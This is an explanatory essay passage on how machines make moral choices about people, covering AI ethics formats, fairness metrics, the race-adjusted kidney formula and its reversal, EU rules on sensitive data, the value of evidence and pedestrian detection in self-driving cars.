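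Five ethicists each answered 28 questions about driving, medicine and rescue work, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 per cent) agreed with GenEth's rules. But one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers (85 per cent). The test was also fairly easy, since 60 per cent of the questions came from cases the program had learned from.

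GenEth records only how well each action satisfies each duty, and nothing about the people involved. This keeps the rule short, but it moves much of the moral judgement into the scoring. An ethicist who gives a child's death 4 points for harm and an old man's death 2 has made age count, even though the rule doesn't mention age.

### Case collections for language models

More recent proposals use cases to guide language models. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose collecting cases with people's judgements of how an AI system should respond to them. They tried the early steps on legal advice, starting with 33 questions, many from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells users' data asked what the company's legal strategy should be.

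Twenty legal experts discussed what would affect the right response, such as whether children play the games and what data the company's advertisers collect. A language model then wrote versions in which the advertisers collect no data, collect it but keep it to themselves, or share it with the company. Under the proposal, members of the public would rate possible responses to each version, from a refusal to a detailed answer, and correct versions that made no sense. Researchers could use the same method to vary B's reason for running into the road and ask people whether that reason should matter.

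An AI system could consult the collection when it meets a new case. The cases remain separate from the model, so people can read them, dispute them and use them with a different model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes another claimed advantage, that people may agree about a particular case even when they cannot agree on a principle. That seems plausible for the crate, where supporters of desert and of Kauppinen's argument about liability could reach the same verdict for different reasons. It would not help in choosing between an 8-year-old and an 80-year-old, since people disagree about the case itself.

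### Free text

A language model can also decide directly from a written description. Nobody has to choose the relevant facts beforehand, and the description can include details such as B having fainted, B being A's grandfather, or a witness contradicting B's account. The model converts the words into numbers, combines these with billions of numbers set during training, and produces an answer one piece of text at a time.

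This format can hold a very detailed description, but it doesn't show how much each fact counts. If asked for its reasons, the model may give ones that don't match what determined its answer. A tester can change one fact and run the model again to see whether the answer changes, but that measures the fact's effect only in that description. The effect may be different when B is also a surgeon, or when the same facts come in another order.

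Baum and Slavkovik divide a machine's moral decision into stages that free text tends to merge. Their example is a program that must decide whether to remove a famous wartime photograph of a naked, injured child from a social network. The program would first evaluate each option on the relevant facts, including the child's nudity, the picture's historical importance and the fact that the child, now a woman, is still alive. It would then work out which options are permissible and choose one. If removing the photograph scored 3 and keeping it scored 4, a reviewer could accept the rule for choosing but challenge the scores. A language model that only answers "keep it" gives the reviewer no such scores to challenge.

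Some systems use a language model only to prepare the record of a case. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes a tool for professional ethics committees that extracts nine kinds of component from a written case, including roles, obligations, actions and constraints. In a demonstration on an engineer's use of AI, the tool extracted more than 130 items, including the engineer's lack of competence in AI, and found 23 similar precedents. A user reviewed and corrected the items at each step. A written case can still contain almost anything, but people can see which facts the tool took from it.

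### Agent, deed and consequence

The *agent-deed-consequence model* has far fewer items to fill in. The ethicists Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed it in 2014 to explain how people judge behaviour, and Dubljević later suggested using it in self-driving cars. On this model, people evaluate the character or intentions of the person who acts, the act itself, and its results, then combine the three into an overall judgement. Breaking a law can therefore be acceptable overall if the reason and the result are good.

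The agent in this model is whoever performs the act being judged. If that act is the car's swerve, the "agent" score applies to the car, or the people who programmed it, and the "deed" score applies to the swerve. B appears only under "consequence", as someone who may be hurt, so B's recklessness has no score of its own.

A designer who wants B's conduct to count has to apply the model a second time, to what B did. Suppose each part scores +1 or −1 and all three parts count equally. Running out on a dare might get −1 for a foolish motive, −1 for running into traffic and −1 for endangering A, a total of −3. Running out to save a child might get +1, −1 and +1, a total of +1. These totals separate the dare from the rescue, but they are only a judgement of B's behaviour, and the car needs a further principle to get from "B acted badly" to "B should bear the harm". Without one, the score could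 easily become a measure of what B deserves, especially if "agent" covers B's whole character. B's conviction from twenty years ago would then count against B, but it would not if "agent" covered only B's intention in running out.

### Comparing the formats

| Format | Facts it can hold | What an inspector can examine | How to enforce an exclusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with weights | Only those on the list | Every feature and weight | Delete the feature |
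| Earlier cases | Also relationships and reasons, if the cases record them | The precedents, and any rule drawn from them | Remove the fact from the new case, the stored cases and the method of comparison |
| Agent, deed, consequence | Anything that affects one of the three scores | The scores, but not necessarily the facts behind them | Forbid the fact in all three scores |
| Free text | Anything people can put into words | The description, and how answers change when it changes | Remove every mention or hint before the model reads it |

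A list of features is the easiest format to check against an exclusion rule such as Germany's. It also suits a car, whose sensors could not supply most of a rich description. Deleting a feature stops the system from using that fact directly, but other features may still indicate it. Telling a language model to ignore B's age is a weaker safeguard, because the age remains in the text and nobody can confirm from the instruction alone that it had no effect. Deleting the age isn't enough either if the text mentions B's grandchildren and pension, which suggest how old B is.

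Hospitals have time to use a richer format, and could combine two formats. A language model would read the records and fill in a short form, and a published rule would decide from the form. Anyone could inspect the rule, and the form could leave out age. But suppose the form asks whether the patient could reasonably have avoided the conduct that made him ill. If the model has read that he is 80, and its answers are more lenient for old people, his age will still affect the decision. Hiding his age from the model would prevent this, but could also mean hiding facts that a fair answer may depend on, such as that he started smoking at 14, when few people knew how dangerous it was.

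## How bias enters and what reduces it

Hiding a smoker's age from the model that fills in his form removes one way for age to affect the decision. The decision may still be unfair to him if his doctor kept poor notes, or if the person who wrote the questions didn't consider people who start smoking at 14. A system is *biased* against a group if it regularly treats members of that group worse without a reason that would justify treating anyone else the same way. A system can be biased even if nobody intended it and every fact in its records is true.

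### From a person to a priority

Bias can enter when people choose what to record. The Seattle committee knew that one candidate was active in his church because somebody had mentioned it. Another candidate might have spent as many evenings caring for a sick neighbour, but people were less likely to mention that. Police files likewise contain only the offences that officers found out about.

Records can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. If a hospital's software underestimates disabled patients' chances of survival, as Germany's Constitutional Court feared doctors might, a rule that favours patients with good prospects will rank disabled patients too low, even though its designers never meant disability to count.

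Many recorded facts are also *proxies*, meaning they carry information about some other fact. In a segregated city, for example, a postcode indicates ethnicity. Designers may choose a proxy because the fact they want is hard to measure, as when they treat a conviction as a sign of how somebody behaves. A system trained on examples can learn to use a proxy that nobody chose.

Even with perfect records, somebody has to decide how much each fact counts, and that decision can be biased. Weights based on surveys, for instance, can leave out the views of children, who do not answer surveys about how cars should treat children who run into the road. Better data about the people involved would not correct this, because the bias comes from how the facts are weighted.

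### The same conduct, twice the convictions

Suppose two groups have 10,000 members each, and 10 per cent of each have committed an offence. The police patrol the first group's streets more heavily, so they catch 60 per cent of its offenders but only 30 per cent of the second group's. Courts convict everyone the police catch and nobody else.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
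| People with a conviction | 600 (6%) | 300 (3%) |
| Offenders without a conviction | 400 | 700 |

If two groups offend at the same rate but one is convicted twice as often, a car or hospital that gave less protection to people with convictions would burden that group twice as often. Checking the records for errors would not reveal the problem if every conviction were correct.

The rule is unfair even by the standard of someone who thinks that old crimes should count. On that view, the 900 convicted people get what they deserve, but the other 1,100 offenders deserve the same and escape it, and their chance of escaping depends on their group. A clean record is also weaker evidence of innocence in the second group, where 7.2 per cent of people without a conviction have offended, compared with 4.3 per cent in the first.

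### Deleting the group from the records

Computer scientists use the term *protected attribute* for a fact, such as ethnicity or sex, that the law or the designers say should not affect a decision. The simplest remedy is to delete it. In this example deletion achieves nothing, because the rule never used group membership. The conviction is a proxy for the group, since the first group makes up 50 per cent of the 20,000 people but 67 per cent of the 900 with convictions.

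Deleting data on group membership also makes the unfairness harder to find, because an inspector would see only that 4.5 per cent of people have convictions.

Designers could delete the proxies too, but most useful facts are proxies for something. A patient's chance of survival partly indicates age, but a hospital that deleted survival estimates could no longer tell whom treatment would help. Deletion works best when a system stores few other facts, as in a car that records only where people are and how fast they are moving.

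### Using the group to correct the record

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a different approach, which is to treat similar individuals similarly. It requires a *metric*, a measure of how far apart two people are for the purposes of the decision. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) states the condition as follows, for every pair of people x and y:

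|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y) + τ

Here f is the system's output for a person, d is the distance between the two people, and τ is a small permitted error. Suppose f is a patient's chance of getting a ventilator and τ is zero. If two patients are 0.1 apart, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

Knowing someone's group can make the metric more accurate. Suppose two people, one from each group, have each committed ten minor offences. At the detection rates above, the person from the first group will have about six convictions and the other about three. A metric that compared convictions would place them far apart. Dividing each person's convictions by their group's detection rate gives 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 and 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10, so a metric that used these adjusted figures would place them together.

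This correction is right on average but can be badly wrong about an individual. It would attribute twenty offences to someone in the second group with six convictions, and no court would accept that. It makes more sense for checking whether a rule is fair to whole groups than for deciding what one person has done.

The metric is also hard to define. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of an employer comparing job applicants who have the same experience but different degrees, where it is unclear how far apart the applicants are. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that whoever sets the policy has to define the metric, and that the method compares only people who are similar. A list of distances for a million people would need about 500 billion entries, one for each pair. For A and B, the metric would have to specify how far apart an 8-year-old and an 80-year-old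 are, which is what defenders and opponents of fair innings disagree about.

Treating similar people similarly does not guarantee that groups fare equally. Dwork and colleagues therefore describe a version that also requires *statistical parity*, in which the people who receive each decision reflect the make-up of the population. In the example, a hospital could achieve parity by disregarding half of the first group's convictions, chosen at random. But then 300 people would keep full protection while 300 others from the same group, with the same record, lost some of theirs. Ignoring all convictions would be simpler and fairer, since the case for counting them was already weak.

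### Changing one fact or a whole history

Changing one attribute in a case and running the system again shows whether the system uses that attribute. This test is easy to run and requires no theory about how society works, but it assumes that everything else about the person would have stayed the same. In an example from *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025), a 27-year-old man with an income of 65,000 has a 60 per cent chance of getting a loan. Changing only his recorded sex leaves his income at 65,000, but he might have earned less if he had been a woman.

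Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a more demanding standard that takes such effects into account. The decision should be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group, with all the consequences that would have had for their life. The formula, in a slightly simplified form of the notation in *Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), is:

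P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

- A is the protected attribute, a is the person's actual group, and a′ is another group.
- X stands for the other facts on record.
- U stands for background facts that nothing else in the model causes.
- Ŷ is the system's decision, and y is any decision it might make.
- A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ and letting everything it affects change too.

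Both sides of the equation start from what is known about the actual person. It requires each possible decision to be as likely as it would be if that person had belonged to a different group.

To use the formula, designers need a *causal model*, a set of assumptions about what affects what. Suppose the police patrol the first group's area more heavily because of who lives there. Someone in that group with six convictions would have had about three in the second group. By this standard, a rule that counts convictions is unfair, but one that divides them by the detection rate is fair.

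Now suppose the police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others for unrelated reasons, and a person's group does not affect where they live. The person would have had six convictions whichever group they belonged to, so the results for the two rules are reversed.

| Test | Rule that counts convictions | Rule that divides convictions by the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the recorded group | Passes (6 stays 6) | Fails (10 becomes 20) |
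| Counterfactual fairness, if group affects policing | Fails (6 becomes 3) | Passes (10 stays 10) |
| Counterfactual fairness, if group does not affect policing | Passes (6 stays 6) | Fails (10 becomes 20) |

The conviction figures are identical under both assumptions, so they cannot show which is correct. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) point out that anyone using the method must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one close to ours. This choice is especially difficult for ethnicity because it is unclear how much of a person's family and upbringing should stay the same.

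Kusner and colleagues think designers should state their causal assumptions openly. This helps because critics can challenge a written assumption, such as one about policing. But a designer could choose whichever assumption makes an existing rule pass, so the choice needs evidence from outside the system, such as a study of how police decide where to patrol.

### Describing and deciding

Another remedy is to have one person or program describe the case and another decide it. The Seattle committee worked this way, so its members could not react to a patient's face or accent. However, a patient whose doctor wrote well still had an advantage.

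A hospital could reduce bias by giving whoever describes the patients a fixed set of questions and not revealing who is competing for the treatment. A second person could answer the same questions from the same records. Where the two disagree, the hospital would know that the answer depends on judgement as well as on the records. Comparing their answers would not reveal a prejudice that both share.

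A car's designers can also separate the software that tracks pedestrians from the software that chooses where to steer. The tracking software may need to register that someone is very small to predict how they will move, but it can pass on only the predicted path. The steering software would then have no direct information about age. Age could still affect its choices indirectly through the predicted path, since young children and old people often move differently from other pedestrians.

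### Race in the kidney formula

For more than twenty years, American doctors estimated how well a person's kidneys work with a formula that used a protected attribute as a correction. The best measure of kidney function is the *glomerular filtration rate*, the volume of blood that the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly requires injecting a tracer and collecting urine, so doctors usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. More creatinine normally means weaker kidneys, but muscular people also produce more of it.

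The first widely used formula for estimating kidney function, published in 1999, included race as a proxy for muscle mass. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, quote the justification that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". The race term raised a Black patient's estimate by 21.2 per cent, and by 15.9 per cent in a later formula, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

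American patients can generally join the transplant list once their estimate falls to about 20. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex have the same blood result, which gives an estimate of 18 without the race term. The white patient qualifies, but the later formula multiplies the Black patient's estimate by 1.159, raising it to 20.9, so that patient has to wait until their kidneys get worse.

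Raising Black patients' estimated kidney function by 15.9 per cent would have been fair if their kidneys really did work that much better than their creatinine suggested. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) checked this against direct measurements in Black patients with kidney disease.

| Directly measured rate | Average error with the race term | Average error without it |
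|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | 5.1 too high | 1.3 too high |
| 40 to 45 | 0.1 too low | 5.9 too low |
| All patients from 15 to 45 | 3.1 too high | 1.7 too low |

With the race term, the estimate was almost exactly right on average for patients with milder disease. It was much too high for patients close to the transplant threshold, where an error could keep them off the list. Zelnick and colleagues followed 1,616 patients and calculated that the race term delayed the median time to reach the threshold by 1.9 years. Removing it would have brought another 127 of them below the threshold during the study. They calculated the delay by applying the formula with and without the race term to the same blood tests, so it doesn't include other obstacles that may have delayed patients further.

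In September 2021, a task force of two kidney organisations recommended a new formula that does not use race (National Kidney Foundation, *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases*, 2021). In July 2022, the national transplant network made race-free formulas compulsory for its purposes.

Some researchers opposed the change. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the race term ensured that Black patients received the same treatment recommendations as other patients with the same measured kidney function. He cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose their diagnosis of kidney disease under the new formula. His argument is serious where the old formula was accurate, but Zelnick and colleagues found that it was inaccurate for the patients to whom the transplant threshold mattered most. They also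 point out that a difference in average muscle mass may not hold for every Black patient, especially if kidney disease has made the patient frail.

Measuring something better than creatinine may reduce the need for a correction. The task force recommended wider use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a review of earlier studies, found that estimates from formulas using both substances were 1.8 too low on average for both Black and non-Black participants, though the figure for Black participants is much less certain. A formula that leaves out race can still be inaccurate. In the study by Zelnick and colleagues, estimates from a race-free formula using only cystatin C were 5.6 too high on average, worse than those from the formula with the race term.

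### Giving back waiting time

Changing the formula did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late. Time on the list counts heavily towards getting a kidney, so in January 2023 the network ordered hospitals to look through old test results. If a Black patient would have qualified earlier without the race term, the hospital had to apply to backdate that patient's waiting time to then. The hospital supplied the evidence, and the network's operator verified it.

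The network had to use race to do this. According to *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), being registered as Black or African American is the first condition for the correction, so a patient wrongly registered as white would not be considered. The network therefore proposed that hospitals keep written procedures for confirming each patient's race. If hospitals had deleted race from their records when they changed the formula, they would have had trouble finding the people the old formula had harmed.

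By June 2025, 21,119 people had received a waiting-time correction, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026). In a study of 181,314 transplant candidates, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, but did not change significantly for other candidates. The study compared trends before and after the policy, so something else that changed at the same time could account for part of the rise.

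Moving some people up a queue normally moves others back. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that the overall transplant rate increased during the study, which may explain why the rates for other candidates did not fall noticeably. After the initial rise, the rate for Black candidates declined slightly each month. A kidney specialist interviewed in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* says the rate levelled off because the policy made up for a past wrong, which it could do only once. But the rate for other candidates declined just as fast, so Black candidates seem to have kept their relative gain.

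Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. Some of the rest had never qualified for one, but others probably lacked the records to prove that they did. Obayemi and colleagues examined 274 Black patients at a Chicago hospital whom the network had identified as candidates. Only 109 received a correction, gaining 2.7 years on average, while 104 had no suitable test results on file. People who learn that they have kidney disease only when they need emergency dialysis have no earlier results. Because the correction relied on such records, it could not reach some of the patients who had received the least care.

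### Sensitive data and European law

Checking whether a rule burdens one ethnic group more often than another requires knowing who belongs to which group. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids organisations to process *special categories* of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. The AI Act originally made an exception for companies that develop high-risk AI systems and need such data to detect and correct bias.

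The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July 2026, moved this exception into a new Article 4a and widened it. Developers of high-risk systems may still process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Organisations that use such systems may now do so too, and so may the developers and users of other AI systems, if the bias is likely to endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. All of them must meet the same conditions:

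- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be effective.
- They must secure the data, for instance with pseudonyms, and limit who has access to it.
- They may not pass it to anyone else.
- They must delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends.
- They must record why they needed it.

Lawmakers said they widened the exception because bias can also come from the organisation using a system, or from systems that are not high-risk. The European Union gives the example of software that assesses applications for public permits and could in effect shut some groups out of public services. But the new part of the exception does not require anyone to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have to, but not until December 2027 at the earliest, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

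In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities listed the use of sensitive data among their concerns about the draft, Mondaq reported. The draft required only that the processing be "necessary", and the Council and Parliament raised this to "strictly necessary". The digital rights group EDRi still complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final law weakens or complicates the safeguards. The worry is reasonable, because a leaked database of patients' ethnic origins can harm them, whatever the reason for creating it. But a hospital that collects no such data cannot check whether it is treating those patients fairly.

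The deletion rule could also prevent a remedy like the American one. If a hospital collected patients' ethnic origins under Article 4a, corrected its formula and then deleted the data, it might be unable to identify the patients the old formula had delayed. It would need a separate legal ground to keep the data.

The exception seems not to apply to self-driving cars, because only a few of the Act's articles apply to AI in vehicles, and Article 4a is not one of them. Age and sex are not special categories, so a manufacturer can test for age and sex bias without the exception. To test whether its cameras miss pedestrians from some ethnic groups more often than others, the manufacturer would probably need another legal ground or anonymous data.

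### When people dispute which facts are relevant

Both sides in the kidney dispute agreed that kidney function should determine when a patient qualifies for a transplant, and that race mattered only as evidence of kidney function. They could therefore compare the formulas with direct measurements. No measurement can show whether a car should spare A because A is 8, so people who disagree about that will also disagree about whether a car that does so is biased.

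"Without bias" therefore has no agreed meaning for age. An inspector can still check whether a system follows its own published standard. If a hospital announces that only short-term survival counts, but its software ranks 75-year-olds below 25-year-olds with the same chance of surviving, the software is biased by the hospital's own standard. Supporters of fair innings might like the result, but they should still object to the hospital misdescribing its policy, because patients cannot challenge a preference for the young if they do not know it exists.

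A system can also follow its published standard perfectly and still be unjust. If the standard gave priority to churchgoers, for example, testing the software would not reveal the injustice.

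## Uncertain facts and the cost of finding them out

In the example of A and B, we know that A is 8 and that B crossed on red. A real car or hospital would have to find out such facts and could get them wrong. Sometimes it would also decide better without knowing a fact. The argument for finding out as much as possible is that a decision-maker can ignore whatever turns out to be useless. That nearly holds for an ideal decision-maker who gets the information free, but cars and hospitals fall short of that ideal.

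### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of the argument in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets it out. If someone has consistent preferences, updates beliefs by the rules of probability, and can make an observation at no cost, the expected value of observing before choosing is at least as high as that of choosing at once. It is higher if some possible result would change the best choice. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note that nobody noticed until 1986, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

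Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator. It would raise one patient's chance of survival by 0.8 and the other's by 0.4, but the doctors do not know which patient is which. If they guess, the average gain is (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6. A perfect test would raise the average gain to 0.8, and a test that is right 75 per cent of the time would raise it to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

The next table splits these averages by which patient the 75 per cent test favours. For example, the test correctly favours A in 37.5 per cent of cases and wrongly favours A in 12.5 per cent. Treating A when the test favours A therefore contributes 0.375 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.35.

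| Policy | When the test favours A | When the test favours B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always treat A | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Always treat B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Treat whomever the test favours | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The bottom row takes the larger number from each column, so its total cannot be lower than that of any other row. Good's proof generalises this. If f(j, k) is what action j contributes when the observation has result k, then

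Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the value of choosing after the observation, and the right side is the value of the best choice without it.

Good applied the result to facts a decision-maker already has, because looking something up in a record is also an observation. An ideal hospital that refused to open a patient's file would therefore lose expected value whenever the file might have changed its choice. Under these assumptions, a rule that excludes such facts can never improve a decision and will sometimes make it worse.

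### Measuring what matters directly

Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, thinks Good's result and the fight against discrimination are compatible. In his example, a factory needs someone strong to chip wood. Men are stronger on average, so an employer who knows nothing else about the applicants can improve the average result by preferring men, but this disadvantages strong women. If the factory tests each applicant's strength and the other abilities the job needs, sex gives it no further information. Statisticians say that the direct measurements *screen off* sex.

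A hospital could do the same with age by collecting more information about its patients. If it measures heart and lung function well enough to predict who will survive, it can leave age out without making the prediction less accurate.

Schurz admits that this works only if the measurements are accurate and cover nearly everything that affects the result. When they don't, using age or sex still improves decisions on average, but some people lose out to others with a weaker case. He doesn't think choosing at random solves this, because it usually passes over even more people with the stronger case. Cars often have to decide without complete measurements, since they cannot, for example, test anyone's heart.

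Screening off also does not make age irrelevant for people who think age matters in itself. For a supporter of fair innings, no medical test can replace a patient's age, because age is part of what the decision is about. Schurz makes a parallel point about affirmative action, where sex is directly relevant to an employer who values having more women on the staff.

### Wrong weights and costly evidence

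As Schurz points out, Good's proof works for any set of priorities, good or bad. Suppose the hospital's software learns which patient has the higher social status and favours that patient. If the poorer patient would gain more from the ventilator in 70 per cent of cases, the average gain is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.6 from guessing. The extra fact helps the software act on its priorities but leaves patients worse off on average.

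Evidence is also rarely free. Ahmed and Salow note in *Don't Look Now* that "free" evidence must take no time and involve no missed opportunities, as well as require no money. The 75 per cent test adds 0.1 to the average gain, so it is worth waiting for only if the wait reduces that gain by less than 0.1. If a day's delay reduced each patient's gain by 0.03, the hospital would still average 0.67 and should wait for the test. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 7 metres in half a second. It can brake while it gathers more evidence, but if it waits for a better view before steering, it may be too late to avoid hitting anyone.

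Ahmed and Salow also argue that looking can mislead an ideal reasoner even when it takes no time or effort. Their example is an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of sixty directions, which you can judge at a glance only to within one position. If the hand points at 53, you can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so you will think the number is probably even, and you will be wrong. The same happens wherever the hand points, so anyone offered a bet on odd or even should decide before looking. Philosophers dispute whether inexact observation works like this. The problem is probably less serious for a camera than for an eye, because software can store the exact reading and designers can measure how often each reading is wrong.

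### A detector that is usually wrong about children

A more common problem is misreading ordinary evidence. Ahmed and Salow cite 1989 work by John Geanakoplos, who showed that free information can make people worse off if they take a signal at face value, forget things or think wishfully. Designers could easily build the first of these mistakes into a car.

Suppose a car's software correctly classifies 90 per cent of children (its *sensitivity*) and 90 per cent of adults (its *specificity*). On a street where 5 per cent of pedestrians are children, 1,000 pedestrians include 50 children and 950 adults. The software classifies 45 of the children correctly, but also mistakes 95 adults for children. Only 45 of the 140 people it classifies as children, or 32 per cent, are children.

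| Detector and street | Share of "child" reports that are right |
|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity, 5% children | 32% |
| Sensitivity raised to 99% | 34% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 83% |
| Original detector on a street where half the pedestrians are children | 90% |

Most of the errors come from the large number of adults, so raising specificity helps far more than raising sensitivity. The same report is also more credible outside a school than outside an office.

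Suppose the designers want a child's death to count one and a half times as much as an adult's. The car must hit one of two people, and the detector reports only the first as a child. A collision would kill the first person with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.8. Since the report has a 32 per cent chance of being right, the first person should count as 1 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 1.16 adults. The expected harm is 0.6 × 1.16 = 0.70 from hitting the first person and 0.80 from hitting the second, so the car should steer towards the first.

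If the software treats the report as certain, the first person counts as 1.5 adults and the weighted risk of hitting them rises to 0.90. The car then steers towards the second person, which raises the chance that somebody dies from 0.6 to 0.8 to spare someone who is probably an adult. A car with no detector would have made the right choice. The detector does no harm if the software uses the probability that the report is correct, but a designer who cannot be sure it will do so has a reason to leave the detector out.

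### What vehicles can perceive

Image software can already estimate a good deal about a pedestrian. *Real-time pedestrian attribute recognition with YOLOv8 and ResNet18* (2026) describes a program that identified the sex of people in test images with 99.89 per cent accuracy and estimated their apparent age with an average error of 4.23 years. That is accurate enough to tell an 8-year-old from an 80-year-old, but not a 16-year-old from a 20-year-old. The program also recognised 61 other attributes with 90 per cent accuracy overall. That figure probably overstates its ability, because most of the attributes will be absent from most pictures, so a program that always answered "no" would also score well. The tests used a standard collection of cropped images, and the program would do worse in a car driving through rain at night.

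A car has to detect a person before it can estimate their age, so a rule that gives children priority cannot help a child the car has not detected. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detection programs on street images and found that hiding someone's legs, as parked cars do, reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of children that eight earlier programs missed was on average 20.14 per cent higher than the share of adults, while the gaps for sex and skin tone were about 1 per cent or less. Manufacturers may have improved on these research programs since.

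A recent crash illustrates the role of perception. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), states that an empty driverless Waymo taxi struck a 9-year-old crossing the road in a Santa Monica school zone on 23 January 2026. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her. According to the company's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour.

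Knowing her age would have added little at that moment, since the car should have braked just as hard for an adult, but it could have mattered a minute earlier. NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator, noted that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and it is investigating how the cars are meant to behave around schools at such times. Waymo (2019) says its cars drive more cautiously around children because it expects them to be less predictable than adults. A car that slows down near children uses age to predict what they will do, and it doesn't put anyone else at risk to protect them.

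### Do trolley cases assume too much?

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that trolley cases give a false picture of how cars decide. In a trolley case, somebody makes one choice and knows exactly what will follow. Roff expected self-driving cars to use something like a *partially observed Markov decision process*, a mathematical model for making a series of decisions with incomplete information. The software assigns a probability to each possible state of the street. It selects an action, such as easing off the accelerator, receives new sensor readings, updates the probabilities and selects again. In training, it learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run, with later rewards counting for less.

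Suppose a car detects a small shape between two parked vans and estimates a 32 per cent chance that it is a child. The car can slow down, which makes any collision less severe and gives it time for a better look before it has to decide whom to hit. Evidence that is impractical to gather in the last half-second may be easy to gather five seconds earlier.

Roff also doubts that anyone could train a car to handle dilemmas. One research team let a drone crash more than 11,500 times while it learned to navigate, but nobody would let a car learn by hitting people. Engineers could simulate the dilemmas, but they would first have to specify the right answer, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Roff would rather examine the objectives that engineers give the software.

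The question about A and B comes up again in setting those objectives. The software needs a number for how bad it is to hit a person, and its designers have to decide whether that number is the same for everyone. In the example with the child detector, every outcome was uncertain, but the choice still depended on whether a child's death should count one and a half times as much as an adult's. Uncertainty makes an answer to that question harder to apply, but it doesn't provide the answer.

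Nyholm also objects to the certainty of trolley cases, but he thinks comparing them with real crashes is bound to be useful. The comparison can help directly because some of the same moral questions arise on the road. Listing the differences, including uncertainty, also helps identify what matters in real crashes. Nyholm thinks it would be a mistake to rely on trolley cases alone, and recommends using them alongside other methods, such as legal reasoning. This seems reasonable, since trolley cases can help designers decide what the weights should be, but Roff's model is a better guide to what a car should do five seconds before a crash.

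### The price of knowing who everyone is

To take account of B's job or criminal record, a car would have to identify B, perhaps from B's face or phone, and then look B up. It would have to do this for everyone it passed, because any of them might step into the road.

The benefit of this identification would be tiny. Suppose that knowing who people are would save an average of 0.2 more lives per forced choice, as the perfect test did for the hospital, and that cars face one such choice for every billion people they identify. It would then take five billion identifications, on average, to save one life. The cars would also record where nearly everybody went, and the police, advertisers or jealous spouses might want to see those records.

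Software that describes strangers in detail already has uses in surveillance. *Open-Attribute Person Retrieval* (2025) presents a collection of pedestrian images labelled with 65 attributes, including age, bags, carried objects and mobility aids. The collection is meant partly for finding a particular person in surveillance footage. A carmaker that installed such software to make finer moral distinctions would also be giving its cars a means of searching for individuals.

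Hospitals already know who their patients are, so using their records does less additional harm, but the harm can still be serious. If a patient expects his drinking to count against him when livers are scarce, he has a reason to lie about it to his doctor, who may then give him worse care because of the lie.

### Gaming

Ahmed and Salow point out that Good's theorem also assumes that making the observation does not affect anything on which the success of the choice depends. The patient who lies about his drinking breaks this assumption too. A single glance at a pedestrian does not break it, but a published policy of looking may, because people change their behaviour when a fact about them earns them protection.

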